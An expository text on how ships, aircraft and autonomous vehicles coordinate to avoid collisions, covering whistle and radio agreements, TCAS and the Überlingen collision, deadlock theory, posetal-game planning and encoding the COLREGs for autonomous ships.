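The U.S. Code's *Maneuvering and warning signals (Rule 34)* (2003) applies the inland signals to motor vessels that meet or cross within half a mile of each other. An officer who agrees with a proposed maneuver repeats the other vessel's signal. An officer who doubts that it is safe sounds at least five short blasts, and both vessels must then take precautions "until a safe passing agreement is made", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Officers may agree by radio, but if they don't, they must exchange whistle signals, which prevail.

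The same blast can therefore mean different things. Suppose Ship A must give way to Ship B, which is crossing from the right. On an American river, A sounds one blast and turns to pass behind B. B's officer sounds one blast to agree and holds course. If A's officer knew only the international code, they would think B was turning to starboard.

The international rules use proposals when one ship wants to overtake another in a narrow channel and the ship ahead has to make room. According to Nautical Know How's *Rule 34*, two long blasts and one short one propose overtaking on the starboard side, and the ship ahead agrees with a long, a short, a long and a short. In open water, the ship ahead only has to hold its course and speed, so the overtaking ship doesn't need its consent. Consent matters when a plan depends on the other ship doing something the rules don't already require.

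At an international safety conference in 1948, Captain Farwell of the US Coast Guard proposed using the American system everywhere. Other countries have never accepted it, which Kemp finds hard to understand because it had long worked well on American inland waters. Kemp thinks it could have saved the *Princess Alice*.

Announcements might have helped there too, but less. One blast from the *Bywell Castle* and two from the *Princess Alice* would have shown both masters that they were heading for the same bank. They would still have had to settle, in less than four minutes, which of them should change course. Under the American system, the same two signals would have counted as a failed agreement, requiring both masters to take precautions at once.

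### Agreeing by radio

Most ships can also talk to each other by VHF, a short-range voice radio. It allows much more detailed proposals than a whistle, but the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022) discourages officers from using it to settle how to pass. The agency reports a significant number of collisions in which one or both ships had been using the radio to try to avoid colliding. This doesn't prove that radio calls make collisions more likely, because nobody counts the calls that prevent one. The details of the cases are more persuasive:

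- In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One officer asked for a port-to-port passing but, because of poor English, meant starboard to starboard. The other ship acknowledged the request, neither crew properly checked what happened next, and the ships collided.
- In a case published in 2006, an officer agreed to pass starboard to starboard with somebody on a different ship altogether. The agreement also required a turn that broke the collision rules.
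- In a 2014 case, the officers of a bulk carrier and a container ship negotiated a manoeuvre that broke the rules, in open sea with very little traffic. They did not speak English, the working language of both ships, so a relieving officer on one of them couldn't tell what they had agreed.

In the 2006 case, according to the agency, the ships would have passed clear if the officer had agreed to a manoeuvre that followed the rules, even though the officer was talking to the wrong ship. An agreement to do what the rules require does little harm when it goes wrong, because the other ship's officer is probably expecting that manoeuvre anyway.

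Talking also takes time. Two ships closing at 30 knots get half a mile nearer to each other during a one-minute conversation. A judge in a 1995 case thought a radio conversation had very probably contributed to the collision, if only because it distracted the officers from their radar. In the *Hyundai Dominion* collision, the officers seem to have spent some of their remaining time arguing by radio about which rule applied.

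Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their name, position and movement. This makes it easier to call the right ship, but the Maritime and Coastguard Agency still discourages radio calls to agree how to avoid a collision. Some small craft, fishing vessels and warships don't carry AIS, a master may switch it off, and a correct name doesn't prevent a misunderstanding or a bad agreement.

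### A promise to keep clear

An officer can also identify the right ship and get a clear promise from it, but the ship may still not act. CHIRP's *Breach of the Collision Regulations Rule 15* describes a ship approaching a harbour at night, in good visibility. Its officer detected another ship nine miles away on the port side. The other ship had to give way, but radar showed that it would cross only 0.3 miles ahead.

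The stand-on ship's officer called the other ship, whose officer asked the stand-on ship to "just keep going" and pass behind. The stand-on ship did have to keep going, but the other officer was proposing to cross close ahead of it instead of keeping well clear. The stand-on officer refused the close pass and asked the other officer to act. The other officer replied, "OK, I will do my best to keep clear".

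Three minutes later, the ships were two miles apart and the give-way ship had not changed course or speed. The stand-on officer turned 40 degrees to starboard, slowed to four knots and made no more calls, to avoid further confusion. The other ship passed 1.7 miles away, and its electronic track later confirmed that it had done nothing to keep its promise.

CHIRP praises the stand-on officer for acting, but would have preferred the whistle or a signalling lamp. An officer can point a lamp at one particular ship, so its crew can hardly mistake who is being warned. But five flashes signal only doubt, and the stand-on officer would not have learned from them what the other ship was going to do.

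### The case for agreeing early

Kemp takes almost the opposite view from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, and sees great value in two ships agreeing early to pass port to port or starboard to starboard when it is safe. Kemp wants ships to have an established procedure for reaching that agreement by whistle, light, radio or electronic message.

Such an agreement could prevent collisions like the one Captain Drew described, in which two ships are set to pass safely starboard to starboard until one officer turns as a precaution. An officer who had agreed to that passing would have good reason to hold course.

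The two views conflict less than they seem to. In the agency's cases, officers improvised in ordinary speech and often agreed to a manoeuvre that broke the rules. Kemp wants a choice between two standard outcomes, and in Drew's example the ships would have agreed to leave a safe passing alone. The agency also accepts that officers may sometimes use the radio in places like pilotage waters, as long as they follow the collision rules as far as possible. A short fixed code seems worth having, but it would still need a reliable way to identify the other ship, because officers who agree to a starboard-to-starboard passing with the wrong ship will be less prepared when the ship they meant to call turns.

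### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners carry a system that negotiates for them, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). International documents call this type of system an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). TCAS works independently of controllers on the ground. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically, and uses the replies to calculate their distance, altitude and closing speed.

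The unit estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. At normal cruising heights, it issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look out, at about 48 seconds. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend, or limit the climb or descent, but never to turn.

Two units choose their directions as follows:

1. A unit that has detected a threat checks whether the other aircraft's unit has already sent it a message.
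2. If it has, the unit chooses the opposite direction.
3. If it hasn't, the unit calculates how far apart the aircraft would be after a climb and after a descent. It generally chooses the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's height if it can get enough separation without doing so.
4. It sends the other unit a message that restricts its choice. A unit that has chosen to climb allows the other only to descend. It repeats this every second while the advisory lasts.

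One unit usually detects the threat slightly before the other and makes its choice first, so the other chooses the opposite direction. If both detect it at the same moment, both may choose to climb or both may choose to descend. Every transponder has a unique numerical address, and when the choices match, the unit with the higher address reverses its choice.

The address also determines which unit may change the plan later. If the aircraft move in a way that makes the original advice unsuitable, the unit with the lower address can reverse its advice, and the other must then reverse too. The units can make only one such reversal in an encounter. Without these limits, they could keep reversing in response to each other, a failure called livelock.

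The designers therefore use the arbitrary rule only when position and timing do not distinguish the roles. Sailors seem to have used the old tack rule in much the same way.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft heading north and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft heading west were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times and distances below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

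| Time (UTC) | Nautical miles apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
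| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The TCAS units had coordinated correctly. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so the units instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. They didn't need the tie-breaker. If both units had selected a descent, the Boeing's unit would have reversed its instruction because its address was higher.

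The controller's plan would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed safely underneath. Russia's right-of-way rule would have worked too. It required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left to descend and one who saw another on the right to climb, so the Tupolev would have gone down and the Boeing up. BFU concluded that right-of-way rules had no practical role that night, because neither crew could judge the other's path by eye in time. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the machine's plan and the other followed the controller's.

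The Tupolev's crew had reasons to trust the controller. They had already begun to descend when TCAS advised a climb, and the controller seemed to have understood the danger. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the TCAS advice, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

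The controller did not know about the advisories because TCAS did not send them to the ground automatically. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls and could not report the descent immediately because the radio channel was busy. The report came 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed it while another aircraft was calling on a second frequency. The controller was working alone at two screens, and the radar did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

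TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew flew the wrong way, but this version did so only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost together, less than 100 feet apart, so neither unit reversed its advice. The advice to the Boeing to descend faster reduced the gap.

### Deciding which instruction takes priority

The written rules did not settle what pilots should do when a controller and TCAS disagreed. FlightGlobal reports that both crews were following their own countries' standard procedures, and that the international rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement". However, BFU reports that one passage in the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, while another prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory.

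Training guidance already gave a clear answer. A letter from the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (2002), repeats advice from 1997 that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the resolution advisory. But BFU found that ICAO's main operating procedures were much less clear. Some crews therefore had access to the priority rule, but not every crew could expect the others to follow it.

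ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier incident, in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with an ACAS advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. In August 2002, ICAO urgently asked governments to stress that pilots must follow advisories. In November 2003, it amended its procedures to require pilots to do so even when a controller gives contrary instructions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004).

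Pilots may still disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must also tell the controller when an advisory prevents them from following an instruction, since ICAO (2003) recognises that controllers may contradict TCAS without knowing it. Once a pilot has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot is returning to the controller's instructions.

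TCAS takes priority at this stage because it updates its information every second and coordinates directly with the other aircraft, whereas a controller may be working from an old radar image. But this works only if both crews obey TCAS. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes an encounter in which the controller told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend while TCAS advised the reverse. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 miles apart horizontally.

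Engineers also changed TCAS itself. Version 7.1 can detect when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one crew is not following the system's advice, and can reverse the advice sooner. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes tests of the new logic on more than eight million simulated encounters. A newer system, ACAS X, has to remain fully compatible with version 7.1, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. Without that compatibility, two aircraft with good collision-avoidance systems could still fail to coordinate their manoeuvres.

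### What a channel must provide

An agent needs to know which other agent it is negotiating with. TCAS can direct a message to one transponder's address, but an officer who calls an unnamed ship by radio may get an answer from any ship within range. The channel must also include every party that can change the plan. At Überlingen, the two aircraft's TCAS units had identified each other correctly, but the controller was not part of their negotiation.

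Both sides also need confirmation, but it can never be complete if messages can get lost. Suppose A proposes a plan and B accepts. B doesn't know whether A received the acceptance, so A acknowledges it. Now A doesn't know whether B received the acknowledgement, and another message only moves the doubt back to B. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. In practice, agents can make the doubt small by repeating messages, as TCAS does, and by checking that the other agent is doing what it agreed to.

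This checking must finish while there is still time to do something else. The stand-on officer in CHIRP's report waited three minutes for the other ship's crew to keep their promise, but still had two miles in which to turn. Language-model agents can often pause and exchange many more messages than two ships can, but each still needs a deadline after which it stops waiting for a reply.

Finally, both agents need to know what to do if the negotiation fails. American inland vessels take precautions, and a TCAS unit that has received no message chooses a direction from the positions of the two aircraft. Ships in open water fall back on the ordinary collision rules. An autonomous ship could therefore fairly readily accept a proposal that matches those rules, but it should require much stronger confirmation before agreeing to depart from them, because a ship that misses the message will probably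 still be following the rules.

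## Why rules for two agents can fail with three or more

A rule that settles which of two agents goes first can leave a larger group stuck, even if every agent understands and obeys it. For example, Germany's road code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), gives priority to whoever comes from the right at a crossroads without signs. If four cars arrive at once, one from each direction, and all want to go straight on, each driver waits for the car on the right and nobody moves.

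Three cars don't deadlock when each driver yields to the car on the right. If no car comes from the west, the driver from the north has nobody on the right and goes first, followed by the driver from the east and then the driver from the south. If a fourth car arrives from the west, the driver from the north must yield to it, and no driver is free to go.

Isloor and Marsland, in *The Deadlock Problem*, a survey of deadlock in computer systems, divide such a crossing into quarters.

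| Car from | Quarters it crosses | Waits for the car from |
|---|---|---|
| South | South-east, then north-east | East |
| East | North-east, then north-west | North |
| North | North-west, then south-west | West |
| West | South-west, then south-east | South |

If all four cars were turning right, each would need only one quarter, and they could all go at once.

The German code requires a driver to give up priority when the traffic situation calls for it, but other drivers may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with that driver. 123fahrschule's *Grundregel Vorfahrt und Verkehrsregelungen* (2023), a driving-school text, says that one driver usually waves on the car to their left. If the driver from the south does this, the cars go in the order west, north, east, south. But neither text specifies which of the four drivers should wave, so four copies of one driving program could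 all wave or all wait.

Even two drivers can end up without a right-of-way rule. The Austrian Supreme Court held in 1977 that if two cars both stop, neither still has priority, because the priority rule covers only moving vehicles. According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1977/9/22 2Ob85/77* (1977), the court found no legal rule for which car may start first. The drivers have to make contact with each other, and if neither does, they share the blame equally.

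### Wait-for graphs

To find deadlocks, computer scientists draw a *wait-for graph*, with an arrow from each agent to the agent it is waiting for. For the four cars, the arrows run from south to east, east to north, north to west, and west back to south. They form a closed loop, called a *cycle*. The cars are in deadlock because none can move until the next one moves. A developer of self-driving cars can look for such cycles in simulation.

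A cycle of waiting agents proves deadlock only if each agent needs the particular thing the next one holds. Suppose robot A is in a charging bay and wants to leave by a narrow lane, while robot B is in the lane and wants a bay. They are waiting for each other, but if a third robot is about to leave another bay, B can go there and clear the lane.

*System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. It also reports remedies from the researcher Havender, each of which removes one condition. Suppose the four drivers have all edged forward into their first quarters, so that waving no longer helps.

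| Condition | At the crossing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent can use each thing | Two cars can't share a quarter | None |
| Agents hold one thing while waiting for another | Each car sits in one quarter and waits for the next | Enter only when both quarters are free |
| Nobody can take a thing from its holder | No car can push another out | A blocked car backs out |
| The waiting forms a cycle | Each car waits for the one on its right | Claim the quarters in a fixed order |

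Some cities apply the first remedy by painting a box on busy junctions and forbidding drivers to enter it until their exit is clear. At this crossing, the cars from north and south use different quarters, so they could go together, and the other two could follow. The drivers would still need a tie-breaker to decide which pair goes first.

Backing out can replace deadlock with livelock. Isloor and Marsland describe programs that keep blocking and restarting each other, and warn that they tend to stay synchronized despite small changes in timing. They suggest making cars roll back random distances, just as computers on an Ethernet network wait for random times. In practice, they say, one driver usually pushes in, which works only if no other driver does the same.

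### One order for everyone

A single order of priority can't produce a cycle. If every agent has a different number and waits only for agents with higher numbers, every arrow in the wait-for graph points to a higher number. The numbers rise along any path, so no path can return to its start, and the agent with the highest number waits for nobody.

Priority to the right ranks cars at a four-way intersection in a cycle rather than a single order. The car from the south yields to the car from the east, which yields to the car from the north, which yields to the car from the west, which yields to the car from the south. Arrival time does give a single order, and most American states use the right-hand rule only when cars arrive together. The transponder addresses that break ties in TCAS also give a single order.

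A priority order works only if the agents agree on it. If three drivers each misjudge the arrival times, the first could defer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A fixed order may also keep the lowest-ranked agent waiting indefinitely if higher-ranked ones keep arriving.

Havender's last remedy orders the resources instead of the agents. Suppose the south-east quarter is numbered 1, the north-east 2, the north-west 3 and the south-west 4, and every car must claim quarters in rising order. The cars from the south, east and north already do so. The car from the west drives through quarter 4 before quarter 1, so it must claim quarter 1 before it enters the crossing. While the car from the south is in quarter 1, the car from the west has to wait at the line. This leaves quarter 4 free for the car from the north, and the others follow in turn.

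The same ordering works for forks in the dining philosophers puzzle and for files that language-model agents share. But it can force an agent to claim a resource long before using it. Isloor and Marsland add that databases can seldom use the method, because a program often must read some records to determine which others it needs.

### When a ship owes different duties to different ships

Three ships form a cycle too if they approach the same point at the same speed from directions 120 degrees apart. Each has one of the others to starboard and must keep clear of it. This need not cause deadlock, because ships can give way by turning instead of waiting. If all three turn to starboard, they go round the point counterclockwise, but each then breaks its duty to hold its course for the ship on its port side.

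The conflict is harder to resolve when a ship is being overtaken. Suppose Ship B is overtaking Ship A on A's starboard side while Ship C is crossing from starboard. A must keep its course and speed for B but must turn or slow down for C. Turning to starboard, the usual way to pass behind C, also takes A towards B.

In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues use an encounter of this kind to show that the COLREGs cover only pairs of ships. Rule 2 permits departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, but it does not specify which duty a ship should set aside. The aircraft system ACAS X has a similar gap. According to the paper, it sets priorities for pairs of aircraft and combines them using rough rules of thumb.

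By the reasoning of the *Ever Smart* judgment, which let a stand-on ship do whatever the other rules required of it, A could turn for C without breaking its duty to B. This is only a partial answer, because B's officer would have to expect the turn and might not have noticed C.

Austin's *The Tricolor/Kariba/Clary Incident* describes a collision in which a ship avoiding one vessel hit another. On the night of 14 December 2002, in fog, the container ship *Kariba* was heading west at 16 knots in a traffic lane of the English Channel. The car carrier *Tricolor* was half a mile behind on its starboard side, overtaking at 17.9 knots. The cargo ship *Clary* was approaching from the south at 13 knots, on a collision course with the *Kariba*.

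The *Kariba*'s bridge team expected the *Clary* to turn and pass behind them, so they held their course. When they saw no change, they turned 30 degrees to starboard in two steps, then put the rudder hard over when the *Tricolor*'s lights appeared. The *Kariba* struck the *Tricolor*, which capsized and sank with more than 2,800 cars. Nobody died. Austin writes that the *Kariba*'s team knew another ship was overtaking, but according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, they didn't realise how close it was.

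In clear weather, the *Kariba* would have been the stand-on ship in relation to both other ships. In fog, Rule 19 discouraged a turn to port because the *Clary* was forward of the beam, and a turn to starboard because the *Tricolor* was behind the beam. The remaining option was to slow down. The *Kariba*'s side argued that slowing down might have put the ship back on a collision course if the *Clary* had then turned as expected, but the courts rejected the argument.

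The *Kariba*'s side also relied on Rule 2, which excuses a departure from the rules only if the circumstances are special and the danger is immediate. The trial court found neither, and said it was "not at all unusual or 'special'" for three ships to pass such a junction together. An appeal court agreed on that point in 2007, but held that all three ships had broken rules and helped cause the collision. The trial court then assigned 63% of the liability to the *Kariba*, 20% to the *Clary* and 17% to the *Tricolor*, according to a later Second Circuit opinion.

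Officers therefore can't count on a court to set aside the two-ship rules just because a third ship is present. The appeal court's criticism of the *Tricolor* may be more useful to designers. The *Tricolor*'s bridge team overtook the *Kariba* even though they knew it was on a collision course with the *Clary*. The court held that the overtaking rule governs "the very choice to overtake". An autonomous ship could apply this by staying out of water that another ship may need to escape.

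### Ranking the duties

Lercher and colleagues propose that regulators rank the law's concerns and let software work out what the ranking means in each encounter. The ranking can be partial, leaving some concerns unranked against each other. For the COLREGs, they rank avoiding collisions above the duties to give way and to stand on. They leave those two duties unranked against each other because the COLREGs do not rank them.

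The software gives each ship three scores for every other ship, one for each concern. A score of 0 means the ship has done what the law requires, and a negative score measures how badly it has failed. For a collision, the score is the negative of the greatest speed at which the two ships hit each other.

A ship then compares its possible plans. Plan Y is at least as good as plan X if, for every score on which Y is worse, Y is better on some higher-ranked score. Suppose Ship A has room to turn without hitting B. Here are four plans for A, with invented scores.

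| Plan | Avoiding collision with C | Giving way to C | Standing on for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| Small turn | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Bold turn | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Bold turn and needless slowing | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The bold turn does worse than holding course on the duty to stand on, but it is better overall because it avoids a collision, which ranks higher. It is also better than turning and slowing, which scores the same on two concerns and worse on the third. But the small turn and the bold turn can't be ranked, because they avoid a collision equally well and each does better on one of the two duties that aren't ranked against each other. Both turns are therefore acceptable.

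If regulators later ranked giving way above standing on, as many existing programs do, only the bold turn would be acceptable. If they added a priority that contradicted the existing ones, the ranking would contain a cycle, which they could use to identify exactly which priorities conflict.

A ship's owner can add private aims such as saving time, but these rank below every legal concern. They matter only when plans have identical legal scores, so no amount of saved time can make up for even a small breach. An owner can also rank duties that the law leaves unranked, but can't reverse a legal priority. Lercher and colleagues call such a change a *refinement*, which keeps every strict preference the law imposes and may add more.

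They model the encounter as a *posetal game*, from "poset", short for partially ordered set. A combination of plans, one for each ship, is an equilibrium if no ship can switch to a plan it strictly prefers while the others keep theirs. The combination is legal if each ship breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do.

The main theorem is that refinement can remove equilibria but never add any. Refinement preserves every strict preference, so a ship that had a strictly better plan under its original preferences still has one under its refined preferences. This means any combination of plans that is an equilibrium after refinement was also one before. An owner's private aims therefore can't make an illegal combination stable. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any equilibrium will remain once every owner has added private aims.

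### Choosing the same equilibrium

Most encounters have several equilibria, and the ships must all choose the same one. Lercher and colleagues use a public scoring rule that compares total collision scores first and then total scores for giving way and standing on. A fixed rule breaks any remaining ties, so the ships still need an arbitrary convention of the kind Lewis described.

The ships also have to find the equilibria without revealing their private aims. In the first method, *belief play*, each ship knows which plans the others can choose and attributes to them only aims they really have. The safest assumption is that they care only about the law.

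1. Each ship lists the combinations that would be equilibria if its assumptions about the others were right.
2. It sends its list to the others.
3. All the ships keep only the combinations that appear on every list.
4. They choose the one with the best public score.

Suppose A lists combinations 1, 2 and 4, B lists 2, 3 and 4, and C lists 2, 4 and 5. Only 2 and 4, which appear on every list, are true equilibria. A ship knows its own aims, so it won't list a combination it would want to abandon. Because it never attributes to another ship an aim that ship doesn't have, it never leaves out a true equilibrium. If the ships run out of time, they can safely use any combination already on every list.

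The second method, *distributed iterative best-response*, requires less knowledge. The ships share one combined plan, and each in turn replaces its own part with the best reply to the rest. They stop when no ship changes its part. Lercher and colleagues have no general guarantee that this will happen, and ships that kept revising their plans forever would be in livelock. Even if the ships stop, they may have settled on a poor equilibrium.

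### Seven simulated encounters

Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters with two to four ships. No ships collided in the equilibria they selected. In the three-ship cycle, all three turned to starboard. In the encounter that combined crossing and overtaking, every ship gave way where it had to, but two ships broke stand-on duties.

The selected equilibria contained 13 breaches of lower-ranked duties. The researchers certified every one as *forced*, which means that the ship could not have done better on that duty without doing worse on one that ranked higher or was unranked against it. Every breach in an equilibrium must pass this test unless the ship had no plan that would meet the duty. If a ship could reduce a breach by doing worse only on lower-ranked aims, it would do so, and the combination of plans would not be an equilibrium. The certification is a useful check on the software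 and gives an auditor a reason for each breach, but it is not independent evidence that the ships behaved well.

The ships' private aims narrowed the choice. In the three-ship cycle, 102 combinations were legal equilibria. Adding each ship's aim of reaching its destination quickly left 17. The number fell to 11 when one ship ranked giving way above standing on, and to 6 when another ship did the reverse.

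The two methods differed mainly in how much information the ships had to send. The last column shows how many starting plans iterative best-response was given when it found the best equilibrium. The options were 1, 5, 10 and 20.

| Encounter | Plans sent in belief play | Average plans sent in one run of best-response | Starts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-ship cycle | 159 | 11.4 | 5 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 22 | 11.4 | 10 |
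| Four ships of different classes | 124 | 17.6 | 10 |
| Four-ship "gauntlet" | 271 | 16.8 | More than 20 |

In four further trials, one ship ignored the rules and went straight to its goal at full speed. An auditor can detect this using only public information, by checking whether the ship's plan was a best legal reply to the others' plans. The check identified the offender in three trials, but in the fourth the ship had to stand on for both others, so going straight was legal. Lercher and colleagues recognise that a ship can exploit this by legally pushing the others towards the equilibrium it prefers.

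These tests were much simpler than traffic in a busy strait. Each ship chose a complete route before the encounter began and could not change it later. The ships also chose from short lists of routes, and the software generally checked every combination. In the three-ship cycle, each ship had 41 routes, which makes 68,921 combinations. With five such ships there would be about 116 million, and with ten about 13 quadrillion.

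Although the ships keep their aims private, they all need compatible software, the same ranking of duties, and a channel that delivers every message. They must also classify the encounter the same way, or they will calculate different legal duties. The officers of the *Sky Hope* and the *Hyundai Dominion* would have failed at that step. A trawler without the software could not take part, so the other ships would have to predict what it would do.

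### A central controller

If one controller decides the order for everyone, the order can't contain a cycle. Isloor and Marsland suggest a police officer for the four-car crossing. They also describe schemes that grant a request only if everyone can still finish afterward. A controller using such a scheme could let the cars from the south, east and north into their first quarters together and hold back only the car from the west. The car from the north could then leave through the empty south-west quarter, followed by the other two. But the controller would have to know in advance where every car was going.

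A central controller for ships would also need information about the owners' aims. It could then calculate the best equilibrium without belief play. Lercher and colleagues treat this only as a baseline, because owners may be unwilling or unable to disclose their aims. They add that existing centralised methods for ships generally can't account for private aims.

Controllers can also contradict another system, as at Überlingen, or give a questionable order at the last minute, as happened with the *Polesie*.

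Central control is most dependable when the controller can withhold whatever the agents are competing for. A program that manages a shared file can block a second agent from writing to it. A controller on shore can't physically hold a ship back, so ships' officers still need rules for when an instruction comes too late or another ship ignores it.

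## Writing the sea rules into autonomous ships

The COLREGs contain few numbers. A ship's officer can obey an instruction to act "early" without deciding how many minutes that means, but a program has to compare a measurement with a number, so each maker chooses its own thresholds.

Programs that steer autonomous ships follow roughly the same six steps, and at each step the rules contain wording that a programmer has to define.

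| Step | Wording to define | What can happen if two makers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sense and track | "in sight of one another" | One ship follows the clear-weather rules and the other the fog rules |
| Classify | "risk of collision", "nearly" head-on | The ships find different kinds of encounter, or one finds none |
| Assign roles | "coming up with" a ship from behind | Both stand on, or both give way |
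| Plan a manoeuvre | "early", "substantial" | One ship turns too late or too little for the other to notice |
| Monitor the other ship | "apparent" that it is not acting | The stand-on ship gives up waiting just as the other turns |
| Override the rules | "immediate danger" | One ship departs from the rules while the other relies on them |

### Sensing and classifying

Under Rule 3, ships are in sight of one another only when one can see the other. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) calls for the international authorities to clarify what counts as sight for a ship without a crew. If Ship A's maker counts an infrared image as sight, A might treat itself as the stand-on ship in fog and hold its course, while the officer on Ship B, who has only radar, expects both ships to take avoiding action.

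A program also needs the other ship's heading, the direction it is pointing, but radar tracks only the direction it is moving. A 2-knot current from the side makes a ship doing 10 knots move about 11 degrees off its heading. For a head-on meeting, *Staying on Spec* allows 10 degrees either side of the bow, and Woerner and colleagues allow 13 by default, so the current alone could change the classification. A ship's lights show its heading, so an officer who sees them might classify the meeting differently from a program that relies on radar.

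"Risk of collision" also needs a threshold. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) reacts only to ships whose predicted time to closest approach and distance at that point both fall below set limits. If two makers choose different time limits, their ships can both hold course as if each were the stand-on vessel.

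Suppose Ship A is heading north at 10 knots. Ship B is behind A's beam on the starboard side, steering 335 degrees at 15 knots. If neither turns, B will cross A's bow and pass about 0.3 nautical miles away. The makers of both ships' programs treat a pass closer than half a mile as dangerous, but A's program predicts 30 minutes ahead and B's only 15.

| | 30 minutes before closest approach | 15 minutes before |
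|---|---|---|
| Distance apart | 3.7 miles | 1.8 miles |
| Direction of B from A | 25 degrees behind the beam | 20 degrees behind the beam |
| Program that classifies the encounter | A's | B's |
| Conclusion | B is overtaking, so A stands on | The ships are crossing and A is to port, so B stands on |

Both programs have accurate sensors and use the exact 22.5-degree line, but neither ship gives way. Under Rule 13, a later change in bearing does not turn an overtaking ship into a crossing ship. But B's program never classified B as overtaking, because it detected no risk until the bearing had already changed.

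The law may not settle which maker is wrong. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues) cites an English case, on the *Nowy Sacz* and the *Olympian*, as authority that the overtaking rule applies whether or not there is a risk of collision. On that reading, B had to keep clear. But Woerner and colleagues report that countries have interpreted the phrase "coming up with" differently, and that most courts also look for an expected pass close enough to call for caution. B's maker could reduce the problem by fixing the ship's role from the first bearing it records, although two ships with different radar ranges might still start from different bearings.

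### A crossing rule in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for stating what must happen and when. The researchers Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff used it to turn some of the sea rules into formulas that a program can check. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, a team that includes both of them, use this version for a ship that must give way in a crossing:

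1. An encounter begins when the other ship is in the crossing sector, on a crossing heading, and on course to come within 1,800 metres, with less than seven minutes left at the present closing speed.
2. If the encounter lasts 60 seconds, the rule applies.
3. Within the next 75 seconds, the ship must have turned at least 20 degrees to starboard.
4. Within 150 seconds of the rule applying, it must no longer be on a collision course.

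The formula also measures how close a ship came to complying. Müller and colleagues divide the number of degrees by which a turn falls short by the ship's fastest rate of turn, about 0.86 degrees a second. A ship that has turned only 15 degrees therefore gets a margin of about −6 seconds, meaning it would need roughly 6 more seconds to finish the turn. A search or training program can use this margin to compare how close different manoeuvres come to compliance.

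With these numbers, a ship could wait until less than five minutes before a collision and still count as acting early. By MAIB's rough times, a give-way ship should act at least 12 minutes before a collision, and the officer of a stand-on ship may act from about nine minutes before. An officer facing this autonomous ship could therefore reasonably conclude that it was not going to give way, when its program had not yet registered an encounter.

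### Ranking rules that conflict

Verma and colleagues put the rules in order, because checking each one separately doesn't determine which to follow when two conflict. Their program checks for immediate danger, then ships with special status, then poor visibility, then narrow channels and traffic lanes, and finally checks whether the ships are overtaking, meeting head-on or crossing. An earlier item generally overrides a later one. The order comes from court judgments and legal maxims, such as the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one.

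In one of their examples, an autonomous cargo ship is following a narrow channel that it can't leave because its draught is too deep. A ferry approaches from starboard to cross. Under Rule 15 alone, the cargo ship would give way. The program ranks Rule 18, which protects ships constrained by their draught, above Rule 15, so the cargo ship should stand on and the ferry should pass behind. The program also records each step so that a court could check the reasoning later.

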